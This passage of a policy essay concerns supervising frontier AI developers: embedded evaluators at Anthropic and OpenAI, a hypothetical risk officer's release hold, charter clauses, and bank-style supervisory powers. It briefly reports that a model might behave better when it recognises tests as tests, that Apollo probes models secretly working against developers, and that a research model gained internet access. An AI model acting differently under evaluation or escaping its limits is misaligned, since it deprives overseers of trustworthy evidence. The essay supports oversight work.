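Anthropic took a step in this direction in October 2026, when it gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, company laptops and roughly the same access as its own risk staff. It compared the METR employees to resident examiners at large banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

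*Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four organizations in November. Apollo Research will investigate whether models secretly work against their developers, and the nonprofit Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, and that the whole program falls short of Altman's pledge in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access.

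The table compares three of the arrangements, using terms from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
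| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts |
| Company's power to block publication | None | No general veto, but a limit on using what employees say | Can't publish results about unreleased models |
| Redactions | Anthropic decides, within fixed categories | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
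| Evaluator may explain how redactions affected the work | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic's redaction categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR can publicly call a redaction unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

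METR has the widest access, but one of Transluce's terms would help a risk officer more. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release. A bank examiner's letter to the board similarly lets directors hear an objection from someone who doesn't work for the chief executive.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's 11 weeks of access to Anthropic, which ended on October 29. METR's team put in the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time jobs, conducted about 15 interviews with employees, and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate.

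They could also compare what the company told the public with what it wrote privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put the figure just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. The discrepancy is small, but an AI risk officer would benefit if executives knew that outsiders might read both versions.

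The public got much less of the evidence. The terms for this assessment let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British House of Commons, asked for the full report, and Anthropic refused on December 4. Writing for the company in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work, but said the material could help other developers go faster. In a letter of the same title, Byrne (2026) replied that this was no reason to withhold a confidential copy, and asked for one by December 11. A bank couldn't refuse to show its supervisor a report because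 the contents might help competitors.

Apollo Research complained that OpenAI had narrowed its AI safety pilot, which could prevent a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers no, arguing that the evaluator METR has too few staff, that its employees have social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The criticism about social ties is fair, and METR discloses them, but it has been willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found several of the supporting arguments weak. One weakness was that the model might have behaved better in tests because it recognized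 them as tests. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A risk officer who wants to delay a release needs that kind of review before the model is released.

Gyges is right that no evaluator can order either company to do anything, and no law obliges the companies to renew the arrangements. The SEC's voluntary program for investment banks had the same weakness because firms could leave it. A contract can make leaving harder. For example, it could run for three years, require six months' notice, and let the evaluator publish the company's reasons for ending it.

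A company can also influence its evaluators by paying them. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators as well, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is the largest corporate user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, and its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. For now, a risk officer should send objections to an evaluator that the company doesn't pay.

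### Customers, investors and staff

Customers spend enough to influence a developer's decisions. The hypothetical developer gains $100 million from the early release. If half of any lost revenue would have been profit, losing just 0.4% of its $50 billion in annual sales would cancel that gain. But customers seldom learn how long testing lasted, and many want the new model as soon as possible. They also have little reason to pay for protection against a biological attack on strangers. They are more likely to support a risk officer who worries about leaked data or unreliable agents.

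Investors are similarly divided. A fund that owns only the developer's shares loses money if a rival gets ahead. A pension fund that owns a little of every large company would also lose if an AI disaster damaged the rest of the economy, so it has more reason to want the extra testing. But a risk officer can't call shareholders in the middle of a dispute, so shareholders have to apply pressure earlier, when the board writes the charter.

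Employees can act faster, and experienced AI researchers are hard to replace. If losing a researcher costs the company $5 million and 20 would resign over the release, the company would lose $100 million, as much as the early release earns. The threat to resign works best before anyone leaves. The Next Web reports that OpenAI has lost its head of safety, its ethics lead and its chief futurist, and there is no sign that these departures made it keep the preparedness team together. A risk officer who resigns may draw attention to a problem, but will no longer be there to judge the next model.

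The charter can help all these groups by requiring the company to announce within 30 days that directors have overruled the officer, and to publish the directors' forecast once the tests are complete. The announcement needn't reveal how the model works or how anyone could misuse it.

### When companies had to keep their own limits

Employees can also use their leverage against a board that tries to restrain the company. On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. The board had full legal power to do this, and investors had no vote. But Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned. They also had money at stake, since the company had been preparing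 a sale of employees' shares. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

This episode is weaker evidence that a board can't restrain an AI developer than people often suggest. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal and attributed it to a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors had also explained very little to the staff. And they used their most drastic power, as a bank supervisor would have to if closure were its only penalty. Delaying one model by 12 days wouldn't threaten the company's future, so employees would have much less reason to revolt.

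Anthropic's policy on pauses is a better test because it didn't involve an attempt to remove anyone. The policy originally committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Its main reason was that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. It also argued that one company alone couldn't achieve some of the safeguards Anthropic had promised for more capable models.

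The first reason is serious, because pausing alone would do Anthropic a lot of harm and might protect nobody if a rival released a similar model two months later. But Anthropic also had rivals when it made the promise. The commitment lasted until keeping it looked damaging to the company, and the people it bound could change it, since the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy and the board approves them.

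Anthropic later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. But a risk officer who could once have told colleagues that the policy required them to stop must now convince them that stopping is a good idea. A board that wants a limit to last should probably choose a smaller one, because competition is a much stronger argument against an open-ended pause than against 12 more days of testing.

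A developer can stop expensive work without an order from a regulator. OpenAI did so from September 20 to October 1, 2026, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

OpenAI's eleven-day pause was about as long as the delay the hypothetical risk officer needs, and it applied to the company's most valuable research. It is therefore evidence against the idea that competition makes any restraint impossible. But OpenAI paused after something had visibly gone wrong, and its leaders seem to have wanted to stop. A risk officer usually has to argue for a delay before an incident, against leaders who want to continue. The pause would be much better evidence for an officer's power if the chief executive had opposed it and been overruled.

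### A charter clause in a disputed release

Suppose the invented developer's board adopted this clause a year before the dispute:

1. *The risk officer receives all test results and the outside evaluators' notes as soon as they exist. Any use of a new model by people outside the company counts as a release.*
2. *The officer may hold a release until outside evaluators have had 20 working days with the model.*
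3. *Only the safety committee, made up of three directors who are not executives, may lift a hold early. It must first hear the officer and an evaluator, and sign a forecast of what the remaining tests will show.*
4. *If the results are worse than the forecast, the committee must meet within two days and decide whether to restrict the model.*
5. *For a year after a hold, the company may not dismiss or transfer the officer, or cut the officer's budget, without the committee's consent.*
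6. *A change to this clause takes effect 90 days after the company publishes it.*

After eight working days of testing, the officer places a hold and names the unfinished biology test. The chief executive can respond in several ways.

| Chief executive's move | What happens | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for the evaluators | The release is 12 working days late and costs about $57 million | The officer gets just over half of the month requested |
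| Offers a "preview" to 10,000 customers | The hold still applies, because outsiders would be using the model | Engineers may obey the chief executive anyway |
| Transfers the officer | The committee has to agree | The committee may agree |
| Asks the committee to lift the hold | The directors hear both sides and sign a forecast | The directors may want the revenue |
| Asks the full board to repeal the clause | The change should take 90 days | The same vote can abolish the 90 days |

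Suppose the committee lifts the hold and forecasts that novices will complete the biology task no more than 15% of the time. The company releases the model on schedule, the evaluators keep working, and 12 days later they report a completion rate of 30%. The committee must then meet to reconsider the officer's case with this better evidence, and it can tell the company to block requests about that kind of biology. This works only because the company runs the model on its own computers. A company can't take back a model it has published for anyone to download, so the clause should forbid the committee to lift a hold early on that kind of release.

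If the chief executive ignores the hold and releases the model, the officer can complain to the committee, and the board can discipline the chief executive. But the clause does not force the directors to act, and they may choose not to if they are pleased with the revenue. The company could copy the clause into its published safety framework, which would make a breach illegal in California, though the fine would be small. It could also give its largest customers the right to cancel their contracts if it releases a model during a hold. A customer that pays $500 million a year could then punish the company for a breach, if the customer were willing to cancel.

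Repeal is harder to prevent. A board can't stop itself from changing its mind, so if five of nine directors vote to repeal the clause, they can repeal the waiting period too. The company could instead put the clause in its certificate of incorporation, its founding document, which Delaware law allows it to change only with a vote of shareholders as well as the board. A listed company would normally need several weeks to arrange that vote, and the 12 working days left in the hold would run out first. But if a few shareholders have enough votes, they could approve the change among themselves sooner.

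If the full board appoints the committee's three directors, it can still replace them, and their successors can hear the officer, sign a forecast and lift the hold the same day. Anthropic created a separate trust to choose some of its directors, and the invented developer could let a similar body appoint the committee for fixed four-year terms. The chief executive would then have to wait for the evaluators or persuade three people whom neither management nor the rest of the board could replace.

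## Choosing which supervisory powers an AI oversight body should have

A charter does little for an AI risk officer when the directors want the revenue as much as the chief executive does. A bank's chief risk officer in that position can still rely on bank examiners. Legislators who want a similar oversight body for AI developers don't have to copy every power bank supervisors have. Some of those powers would be useful almost immediately, while others depend on measurements that nobody can make yet.

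### The case for supervising developers

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills argues that governments should supervise these companies much as they supervise banks. He defines supervision as a right to information that companies don't publish, combined with discretion over how to respond. Officials could read internal documents, observe meetings and interview staff at every level. They would begin with informal advice, but they could also delay, prohibit or undo a release, or require changes to a model. The legal basis would be a ban on certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, by companies that refuse supervision, so a developer could avoid supervision only by giving up frontier AI.

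Wills favors supervision mainly because many of the worst risks are still speculative, so detailed rules written now might restrict harmless work and miss the real danger. Officials who watch developers from inside can wait to act until they see something worrying, but they can also use that discretion arbitrarily. Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore accepts supervision only where no other kind of regulation would achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of official discretion, and supervision could achieve it.

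The hardest condition to meet is ruling out other kinds of regulation. In the invented dispute, a rule requiring 20 working days of outside testing would have prohibited the chief executive's eight days without a supervisor having to judge anything. But if the evaluators discovered on day 19 that the model helps with a dangerous task nobody had planned to test, a rule written in advance couldn't set the right amount of extra testing. Somebody would have to judge, and at present the people who judge work for the company that gains from the release.

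Regulators of large banks and nuclear plants also supervise continuously, through frequent reports, regular meetings and unscheduled questions, and they assign each company a dedicated team. AI developers justify the same expense because, like large banks, they are few and complicated, they change quickly, they could do enormous harm, and they could learn to game a predictable annual report. A developer may also use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and officials who arrive only for the release would miss that period.

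This doesn't show that the approach would work for AI. Banks and nuclear plants may get this much attention partly because their failures frighten voters. The thrift study is much better evidence that supervision restrains banks, but the supervisors in that case already understood mortgages.

### Access, private meetings and a permanent team

**Inside access** would let officials read the risk officer's objection without the officer having to send it. They should see whatever the company's safety staff rely on, such as test results, records of a model's reasoning, and versions of the model without its usual refusals. They seldom need the training algorithms, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. The EU can already request much of this, but an American body would need a statute that grants access and makes it an offense to refuse or mislead officials.

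Officials can supervise evaluators' access without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. They can see that the evaluators had eight days and asked for more, even if they don't know what the evaluators would have found with more time.

**Private meetings**, held monthly as in banking, would let the officer explain what the documents leave out. But if officials act on something only the officer could have told them, colleagues will start withholding information from the officer. Officials should therefore find independent evidence before using anything from these meetings, and the law should forbid the company from asking what the officer said.

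**A continuing team** makes both powers more useful. Its officials will know the company well enough to recognize when an "update" is really a new model, and the risk officer won't have to explain the release process to new officials during a dispute.

A full bank examination would be too slow for most AI releases. Michael Hsu, who ran the OCC until February 2025, writes in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) that an examination can take a team of up to a dozen people six to 12 weeks. Six examinations of the maximum size and length would take 864 person-weeks, almost a full year's work for a 20-person team. Hsu would keep examinations for the most serious risks, use a company's own risk reports and internal audits for continuous monitoring, and automate routine checks. An automated check at an AI developer could alert officials whenever somebody switches off a safety monitor.

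### How many supervisors it would take

In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies, or 120 to 160 in total. Teams of the same size at three to six frontier developers would require 45 to 120 people. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts five to ten American companies at the frontier, which would raise the range to 75 to 200 people.

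These figures leave out the staff who would build tests, handle legal disputes and compare one developer with another. If they increase the headcount by half, six developers would need up to 180 people. The body has to compete with AI companies for staff, so if each person costs $600,000 a year, including overheads, the total would be up to $108 million a year, or $18 million for each developer. The hypothetical San Francisco company would pay less than a fifth of what it earns from releasing one model a month early. Computing power for tests would cost extra.

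Recruitment is a bigger problem than money, because few people can test frontier models well and most of them already work for the developers. A new body should probably start with five or six people at each developer and give them strong access rights, instead of waiting until it can fill every post.

### Findings and ratings

**A written finding** would turn the risk officer's opinion into a demand that the directors must answer. In the hypothetical case, officials could require the company to finish the biology test within 20 working days and to block requests about that kind of biology until the test is finished. The chief executive could still disagree, but could no longer describe the problem as one employee's excessive caution.

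The law would have to define what justifies a finding. Bank examiners must now base findings on material financial harm, which has no obvious equivalent in AI oversight. Officials could begin with failures that are easier to establish, such as testing that fell short of the company's published framework. They should also be able to act on an alarming test result even if the company followed every procedure, so that they don't concentrate on process as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did.

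**A confidential rating** would affect an AI developer less than it affects a bank. A bank's rating influences its deposit insurance premium and whether supervisors let it expand. An AI developer pays no such premium and needs no such permission, so a score of 3 out of 5 would have little practical effect.

Legislators could give the rating a consequence. For example, a developer with good controls might face a 10-day review before each release, and one with poor controls a 30-day review. If delay costs the invented developer $100 million a month, the extra 20 days would cost it about $67 million per release. Its risk officer could argue that overriding the officer's objections would hurt the rating and delay every later model. But officials would have to score very different companies consistently with only a handful to compare, and a rating based on weak evidence would weaken the officer's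 argument.

### Appointing and dismissing the risk officer

Requiring the oversight body to approve appointments would stop a developer from choosing a risk officer with no relevant experience, and requiring it to approve removals would make it harder to get rid of a good one. Officials would need only a few staff to use these powers, and would not need to measure AI risk. The law would have to define the post by its duties, because developers use different titles for it. It would also have to cover transfers as well as dismissals.

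The government could misuse the power to approve appointments and removals by rejecting an officer whose politics it dislikes or keeping a compliant one in place. A notice requirement would be safer at first. The company would tell supervisors 30 days before the officer left, and they would interview the officer alone. The board would still decide whether to remove the officer, but it would know that supervisors would hear the officer's account. If companies kept removing officers soon after disputes, legislators would have a good reason to require supervisors' approval.

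### Stopping a release

**Release approval** would help the hypothetical risk officer more than any other power, because the chief executive would have to convince someone outside the company before earning the $100 million. It also requires better measurements than the other powers do.

Suppose developers release 40 frontier models a year, two of which are dangerous, and a public body's tests flag 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. In an average year the tests would flag 1.6 dangerous models and 3.8 safe ones. About 70% of the flagged models would be safe, so a permanent ban on every flagged model would be hard to defend.

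A delay is easier to justify. If each flag delayed a model by a month at a cost of $100 million, the delays would cost $540 million a year. They would be worth it if catching a dangerous model in time prevented more than about $340 million of harm, assuming the extra month was enough to make the model safe. Officials with mediocre tests can therefore reasonably hold a release for more testing, well before their tests are good enough to justify licensing every model.

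Routine approval could also make the risk officer's job harder. Once a model has passed the official tests, colleagues will treat any remaining objection as a personal worry. The oversight body should state which risks it tested, so that the officer can still raise risks it did not test.

### Penalties and what happens without them

**Graduated penalties** might begin with a letter to the board, followed by public disclosure, daily fines, a limit on new releases and finally the loss of permission to train frontier models. The smaller penalties matter because, as with banks, a threat of closure over 12 days of testing would not be credible.

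An oversight body with access inside the company can deter early releases with smaller fines. The hypothetical developer gains nearly $5 million for each working day that it releases early. If officials had a 10% chance of noticing, the fine would have to be about $48 million a day to cancel that gain. If a team inside the company were almost certain to notice, $5 million a day would be enough. A body with weak access would need fines so large that it might hesitate to impose them.

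The table sets out what each power requires and how much would be left if legislators copied it without penalties.

| Power | Law needed | Staff and measurement | Could a voluntary or private body use it? | Value without penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside access | Right to documents, staff and systems | Few staff; no measure of risk | Yes, while the company agrees | Moderate, until the company refuses |
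| Continuing team | Funding and a right to stay | 15 to 20 people per developer | Yes, under a contract | Moderate |
| Private meetings | Confidentiality and a ban on retaliation | Few staff; no measure of risk | Yes, but a contract protects the officer less | Moderate |
| Findings with deadlines | A standard for what justifies one | Specialists; some measure of risk | It can write them but can't enforce the deadline | Low, unless directors or the public react |
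| Confidential rating | Consequences for a low score | A scale that works across companies | Yes, but companies may look for a lenient rater | Almost none |
| Approval of the officer's removal | A legal definition of the post | Few staff; no measure of AI risk | Only if the company's own rules give it a vote | Low |
| Release approval | A ban on releasing without it | Many testers; the best measurements | A private body can test, but needs public authority to block | Almost none |
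| Graduated penalties | Statutory powers and a right of appeal | Lawyers and investigators | Only those in a contract or membership rules | Not applicable |

If an oversight body cannot impose penalties, the information it obtains still has some value because directors, journalists and legislators can use it. Ratings and release approval have almost none, because a developer could accept a bad score or release a model without approval. They might even do harm, since the developer could advertise that it had an official rating.

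### Government, industry or licensed verifiers

The leading developers say they want outside testing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis have each proposed a body that could limit access to models it judged too dangerous. SiliconANGLE reports that Amodei suggested a framework like the Federal Aviation Administration's supervision of aviation.

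In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis prefers a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates American brokers under the SEC's oversight. Developers would provide most of its funding. At first, they would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers.

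Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered a similar plan in July. In September, OpenAI announced that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The accord that six companies signed two weeks later did not create such a body.

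Whether a company can leave supervision matters more than whether the supervisors are civil servants. FINRA is private, but brokers generally have to join it to deal with the public, while Lehman could have left the voluntary program run by the SEC, a government agency. Hassabis's body would therefore be weak during its voluntary stage and could become strong afterward.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) instead proposes rewarding certified developers with protection from some lawsuits. A public commission would license several private verifiers, and developers could choose one to audit them every year. A certified developer couldn't be sued when customers misuse its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball compares developers to telephone companies, which aren't liable for frauds that people commit by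 phone. Ball also thinks competing verifiers would find better methods than a single agency.

The exception for recklessness could help a risk officer a great deal, because the company could lose its protection if the chief executive ignores a written warning and a customer then uses the model for an attack. But since the general protection covers ordinary mistakes, the officer can no longer warn that such a mistake will lead to lawsuits over misuse.

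The size of the reward also limits what a verifier can demand. Suppose the protection is worth $300 million a year to the hypothetical developer. A verifier could insist on 12 more days of testing, which would cost $57 million, but probably not on withdrawing a model that earns $2 billion. If another licensed verifier would accept eight days, the first couldn't insist on 12.

Ball anticipates that verifiers will compete to be lenient. If the commission found a verifier negligent, it could revoke the verifier's license, and every developer the verifier had certified would lose its protection. Developers would then have a reason to avoid the most lenient verifiers. However, revocation resembles the old threat to close a bank, because a commission may hesitate to expose three large developers to lawsuits when the verifier mishandled only the fourth. The commission would therefore also need milder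 penalties, such as fines for the verifier.

| | Government supervisor | Industry body under public oversight | Licensed private verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a developer leave? | Only by giving up frontier AI | Yes, until review becomes compulsory | Yes, if it gives up liability protection |
| Strongest sanction | Stopping a release or revoking a license | Keeping a model off the US market | Withdrawing certification |
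| Main weakness | Political control and scarce staff | Dependence on the largest developers | Competition to be lenient |

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to protect models from theft and tampering, based on a study of seven sets of security rules in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals. It rates government-enforced standards high for both security and compliance, and industry-led certification medium-low for both. Government standards would also burden companies the most. The comparison covers only security, but an industry body that depends on voluntary participation would have the same reason to keep its other safety requirements mild.

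American law may also limit the powers of a private body. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) presents a paper by the law scholar Kevin Frazier on whether Congress can delegate this much authority to a private body. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A federal agency might likewise have to confirm an AI body's order before the order could stop a release.

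A public supervisor should probably hold the access rights and impose the penalties, while private evaluators do much of the testing. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, similarly thinks self-regulatory organizations could be one part of AI regulation but never all of it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggests a useful funding arrangement in which developers would pay for shared testing equipment but would not fund the people who define what counts as safe.

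### Supervising without an agreed measure of risk

Critics can fairly ask what an AI supervisor would examine. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and that a certificate soon goes out of date when the model keeps changing.

Even deciding whom to cover is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in 2024, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used too little computing power to be covered by a proposed California law. They would instead cover companies based on their annual spending on AI research. This would also cover risks that don't come from any one model, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system. Wills's ban on unsupervised training would work better with a spending threshold like this.

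They also argue that one of the first tasks of regulation is to reduce the uncertainty. This is a good argument for access and continuing teams, which produce the evidence that a measure would need, but a weak one for release approval and ratings, which depend on officials already being able to tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

### Capture and scarce expertise

Regulatory capture happens when officials come to serve the companies they regulate. Some officials hope for a well-paid job at one of them, and others spend so much time with a company's staff that they adopt its outlook. Permanent supervisory teams make capture more likely, and confidentiality makes it harder to notice. Hsu recalls that before the 2008 crisis, supervisory teams applied different standards, and many believed their own bank was above average.

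Regulators have several remedies, though most of them have a cost:

- Moving officials to another company at least every five years brings in fresh judgment, but a 20-person team would lose four experienced people a year.
- A ban on working for a supervised company for a few years after leaving removes one temptation, but it will put off some of the best candidates.
- Reviews by another agency catch lenient decisions, but they slow down urgent ones. Hsu found that the committees regulators set up after 2008 made teams more consistent at the expense of speed.
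- Examining the same issue at every company makes an unusually lenient team easier to spot.

Comparing companies is the most promising of these powers for AI because there are so few developers. If five developers gave outside evaluators 20 days and the sixth gave eight, the sixth company's team would have to explain why it had accepted that. The company's risk officer would also have a strong argument, and its chief executive could no longer claim that the other developers do the same.

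Private verifiers need their own safeguards. Ball suggests making their staff sell shares in AI companies and limiting how many staff can come from the industry. Desai wants assessors to disclose their business ties before starting and to accept independent checks of their work.

However, strict limits on hiring from the industry would worsen the shortage of experts. Frazier doubts that existing government systems can detect the risks or judge the companies' safeguards. Wills replies that a government can attract people with public service and real decisions to make, even if it pays less. Congress has also let bank regulators pay higher salaries than most federal agencies do, and could do the same for an AI oversight body. A body whose staff couldn't understand the risk officer's evidence would be worse than a small one, because its failure to object would look like agreement.

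### Secrets and political control

A body with access to every unreleased model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, as the Council on Foreign Relations warns. Supervisors can reduce the danger by testing models on the company's premises without taking a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But the developer may be able to record secret test questions run on its machines, so supervisors would need a steady supply of new ones. Hassabis proposes updating the tests about every quarter.

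Political control is a harder problem. Claims Journal reports that in June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and that OpenAI made significant changes to a model before releasing it. Both companies called the government's demands excessive. An AI risk officer gains little from interventions like these, because nobody can predict which evidence will prompt the next one.

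In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) favors independent standards and audits over a regulator that the White House controls. The worry about White House control is reasonable because oversight is already close to the president. Stan notes that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed the accord's deadlines with the companies. A commission with members chosen by both Congress and the president would help limit that control, but the Supreme Court has widened presidents' power to dismiss such officials.

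A private body wouldn't be free of politics either, because a government can threaten to end its authority. A narrow mandate, written reasons for every order and a quick appeal to a court would be more practical protections. They would make it harder to punish a company for its opinions, but they wouldn't stop an administration from neglecting supervision, as the recent retreat in banking illustrates.

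### Slower innovation

Claims Journal quotes David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, complaining that America is "tying itself in knots" with demands for government approval while a Chinese rival catches up. A month's delay could matter in a close race, but inside access, private meetings and notice of the officer's departure do not delay a release. A team that follows a model during training can also finish much of its work before the planned release date.

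Supervision could also protect the leading developers from competition. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Steele warns against a system that benefits a few established companies. Supervisors could charge fees in proportion to revenue and exempt companies far from the frontier. Nobody from a large developer should vote on whether a smaller rival may release a model.

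### An order of adoption

A legislature could introduce the powers in four steps, beginning with those that need the least agreement about AI risk.

1. **Access, private meetings and 30 days' notice before the risk officer leaves.** Penalties for refusing access, lying or retaliating should start on the same day. Officials can prove these offenses without knowing how dangerous a model is.
2. **Written findings with deadlines, backed by daily fines.** By then, each team will know its company, and officials will have compared all the developers on a few important questions.
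3. **Power to hold a release for up to 30 days.** Officials would have to name the unfinished test or the alarming result, and the developer could appeal immediately.
4. **Ratings and routine release approval.** These should wait until officials have predicted how a good number of models would behave and checked their predictions after release.

If requiring notice of the officer's removal proved too weak, legislators could require the oversight body's approval at any point after the first step. The power to hold a release could also come earlier. A mistaken 30-day hold would cost the hypothetical developer $100 million, whereas nobody can undo an epidemic, so legislators who think such a disaster could happen soon should include this power from the start.

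Hassabis would begin with voluntary reviews before release, which companies could start next month without waiting for Congress. But these reviews concentrate oversight at the moment when the most money is at stake, and they rely on the least mature tests. In the invented case, the chief executive who refused to wait 12 days for the company's own evaluators could also decline to volunteer the model for a 30-day review.
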